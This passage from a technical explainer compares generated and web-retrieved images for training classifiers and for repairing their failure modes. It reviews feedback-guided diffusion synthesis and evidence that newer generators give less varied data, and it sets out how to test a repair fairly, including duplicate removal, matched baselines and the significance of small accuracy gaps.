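It took about 500,000 generated images to train a model as well as 15,000 retrieved ones did, and the two models were equal only when a linear classifier did the final step. When the models had to match images to class names directly, the one trained on retrieved images scored 39.5% and the one trained on generated images scored 28.9%. Training on generated images lowered accuracy on this direct test for ImageNet, cars and flowers. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set also gave a worse result than using the retrieved set alone.

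The generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or arrangement of wheels, details that distinguish one aircraft model from another. The images also had blurs and other traces of the generator. To separate the two problems, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. With a medium amount of noise, this kept the engines and wheels correct but gave the photographs the generator's blurs. Training on these images was worse than training on the original photographs but much better than training on fully generated images, so both problems matter. For ImageNet's broader classes, the blurs did little harm until the noise was fairly strong.

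Geng and colleagues also describe earlier studies that trained ResNets from scratch. When the real training data was only a small part of ImageNet, retrieved images helped more than generated ones, even if researchers had adapted the generator to ImageNet. The two helped about equally when the real data was all of ImageNet.

None of this directly tests whether a failure mode can be repaired, because the images covered whole classes rather than hard subpopulations. But it does suggest searching for real images before generating new ones. The web has plenty of photos of white cats on grass, for example, and a search can find them without introducing a generator's errors. Geng and colleagues expect generation to be most valuable for combinations that are rare or absent in the generator's own training data, because a search fails there. Generation could also help a hospital, which may be unable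 to share or search the real images.

### Steering the generator with the classifier's answers

A hard caption tells the generator what kind of picture to draw, but the generator gets no information about whether the classifier finds the result hard. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, let the classifier influence each picture while the generator draws it. At every denoising step, the picture changes in the direction

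$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) + \omega\,\nabla_x\,\mathcal{C}(x,y)$$

Each $\nabla_x$ is the change to the picture $x$ that most increases the quantity after it. The first term makes the picture more realistic, the second makes it look more like class $y$, and the third makes it more useful for training according to a criterion $\mathcal{C}$. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\omega$ set the strength of the last two terms. An unfinished picture is mostly noise, so at each step the method estimates the finished picture and gives that estimate to the classifier.

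The researchers tried three criteria: the classifier's loss, a score for how far the picture's features lie from the class average, and the entropy of the classifier's answer,

$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $y$. Entropy is high when the classifier is unsure. With two labels, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 0.06 for 99% and 1%.

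One test used NICO++, which has 60 classes of animals and objects in six settings. Some combinations of class and setting had 811 training images and others had none. The researchers generated 229,000 images to bring every combination up to 811, trained a ResNet-50 on the real and generated images together, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
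|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 85.3% | 35.0% |
| With pictures from text prompts | 86.0% | 32.7% |
| With pictures guided by feature distance | 84.7% | 40.8% |
| With pictures guided by loss | 84.6% | 45.6% |
| With pictures guided by entropy | 85.3% | 49.2% |

Training on plain generated pictures did not improve accuracy on the worst combination of class and setting, although the prompts named both. Training on pictures guided by entropy raised accuracy on that combination by 14 points without lowering the average. The best method without generated pictures, which retrains the last part of the network on balanced data, reached 43.3%.

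The guided pictures had another advantage. The generator also received the embedding of a random real image of the class, which prevents some pictures of the wrong meaning of a class name. Given only the word "sorrel", for example, the generator drew the plant, but the ImageNet class is a horse. The researchers blanked out random parts of the embedding so that the pictures wouldn't all resemble the real image.

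A further experiment separates these effects, using a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. Validation accuracy was 59.5% with images generated from text alone, 60.2% with partly blanked image embeddings added, and 65.7% with entropy guidance added as well. For classes with fewer than 20 real images, the figures were 50.7%, 54.8% and 57.7%. Entropy guidance, which is the classifier's feedback, therefore produced most of the average gain over text alone but less than half of the gain on the rarest classes.

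The entropy-guided images were more useful for training even though they were less like real photographs. Their Fréchet Inception Distance from real images was 21.4, compared with 13.6 for images generated without the guidance.

If $\omega$ is too high, the pictures stop showing the class. In Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' example of an African chameleon, strengthening $\gamma$ gave typical chameleons that were easy to classify, while strengthening $\omega$ gave stranger ones and could eventually produce pictures without a chameleon. This may be why entropy worked better than loss. The easiest way to make the loss on "chameleon" very high is to generate a picture that clearly isn't one, but that picture has low entropy because the classifier is sure of its answer.

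The method needs access to the classifier's weights to compute the third term. In the NICO++ test, the researchers also knew which combinations were scarce, and a failure direction could be useful when nobody knows this. Since CLIP's image encoder is a network, one could use the negative of the SVM's decision value as the criterion $\mathcal{C}$. This would steer the pictures towards one consistent failure mode instead of towards anything that is hard for the classifier. The idea seems to be untested.

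### Generating new images as the classifier learns

A picture that is hard at the start of training may be easy later, so Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues generate pictures in rounds (*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, 2025). The classifier trains on an initial set until its accuracy on real validation images stops improving. The generator then makes new pictures using entropy guidance from the current classifier, and training continues on the enlarged set.

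All the training images in these experiments were generated. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the method beat earlier work with 3.4 times fewer images and a sixth of the training steps. On the full ImageNet, it did so with 8 times fewer images and 30% fewer steps. It also used as little as a fifth of the compute needed to generate a large set and discard the easy images.

The paper supports this with a mathematical model. Images are random vectors $x$, and the correct label is the sign of $w_0\cdot x$ for a fixed vector $w_0$. A linear classifier trains only on images selected by their score along another vector, $w_s$. In this model, choosing images close to the boundary gives higher accuracy from fewer examples. The benefit is smaller when $w_s$ is poorly aligned with $w_0$, because the scores are then a poor guide to difficulty.

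In this model, every selected image has the correct label, however close it is to the boundary, but a generator can't guarantee correct labels. As generated images get closer to the boundary between cats and dogs, an image labelled "cat" becomes more likely to show a dog, and training on that image teaches the classifier a wrong answer.

### Better-looking generators can be worse sources of training data

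Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a newer generator may not repair a classifier better. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training sets, each with 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, accuracy tended to fall as the generators got newer. It was also lower for generators that scored better on standard benchmarks of how well they follow prompts.

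One cause was a loss of variety. Newer generators mostly produced a narrow range of attractive pictures and had lower coverage, which is the share of real images that have at least one generated picture among their near neighbours in CLIP's space.

Texture was another cause. The disadvantage of generated images shrank when Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted all the images to depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and surface detail. The disadvantage was much larger for a classifier that had to rely on texture because it could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The generated images were also less realistic in fine detail than in coarse detail.

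Longer prompts helped the newer generators, which need a lot of detail to produce varied pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training image in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. They call this a best case, since someone who generates a whole training set usually has no real images to describe.

Jain and colleagues generated all 100 pictures of a class from one caption. Given a single caption, a newer generator might well draw the same attractive white cat on the same lawn a hundred times. A developer repairing a failure mode already has examples of it, so it would probably be better to caption each of the training images with the lowest decision values separately and generate a few pictures from each caption. This would also preserve features that the hard caption leaves out, such as pose.

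Generated images can still be very useful when a classifier trains on adversarially altered images to learn to resist such attacks. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report that adding 4 million generated images on ImageNet raised one network's accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 71.9% to 74.4%. On CIFAR-10, another network's accuracy under attack was 63.4% with 1 million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million, although it also trained six times as long on the larger set.

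The CIFAR-10 generator had learned only from CIFAR-10, so its pictures contained no information that the real training images lacked. They still helped, probably because training a network to resist attacks overfits badly and a fresh supply of similar images prevents that. A generator's pictures can therefore be useful even if they add no information. But these networks trained on millions of pictures in the style of their own dataset, and the aim was to resist attacks across all classes, so the results are little evidence of how much a hundred pictures of a white cat would help.

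### How to test a repair

A developer can't use the same images or captions both to make a repair and to test it. If the classifier trains on some of the test images, it may memorize their labels. This can happen by accident with images from the web. Geng and colleagues removed retrieved images that duplicated any in their test sets. Validation images are also unsuitable for the final test, because the SVM's direction and the caption both came from the classifier's errors on them.

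A subtler problem comes from using the same caption to generate training images and to find test images. Jain and colleagues did this with "a photo of a white cat on the grass", although their test images were real and weren't used in training. If CLIP responds mostly to green backgrounds, the generator may produce very green pictures, the classifier may learn that green can go with cats, and the test may consist of cats on green backgrounds. Accuracy would then rise even if the classifier were no better at recognising white cats.

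To avoid this, the developer should test on real images that people, not CLIP, have sorted by colour and setting. Generated pictures can't replace these, because a classifier trained on a generator's pictures may have learned that generator's style.

Retraining on 100 extra images per class can help simply because there are more images, as the random choice did on CIFAR-100. A fair test therefore compares the repaired classifier with one retrained in the same way on an equal number of ordinary images, and preferably also with one retrained on real images found by searching. The results should also include accuracy on the other subpopulations, because average accuracy can hide a new failure, just as it hid the original one.

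When both classifiers are tested on the same images, the comparison depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs of white cats on grass. The repaired classifier gets 12 right that the comparison classifier got wrong, and gets 4 wrong that the other got right, so its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher. But if each of those 16 images were equally likely to favor either classifier, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With 400 photographs and the same proportions, 48 against 16, it would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

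If the developer adjusts the repair after seeing the result, the next test needs new images. The developer can also fit a new SVM to the repaired classifier's errors on fresh validation images and check whether white cats on grass are still at the hard end of the direction.
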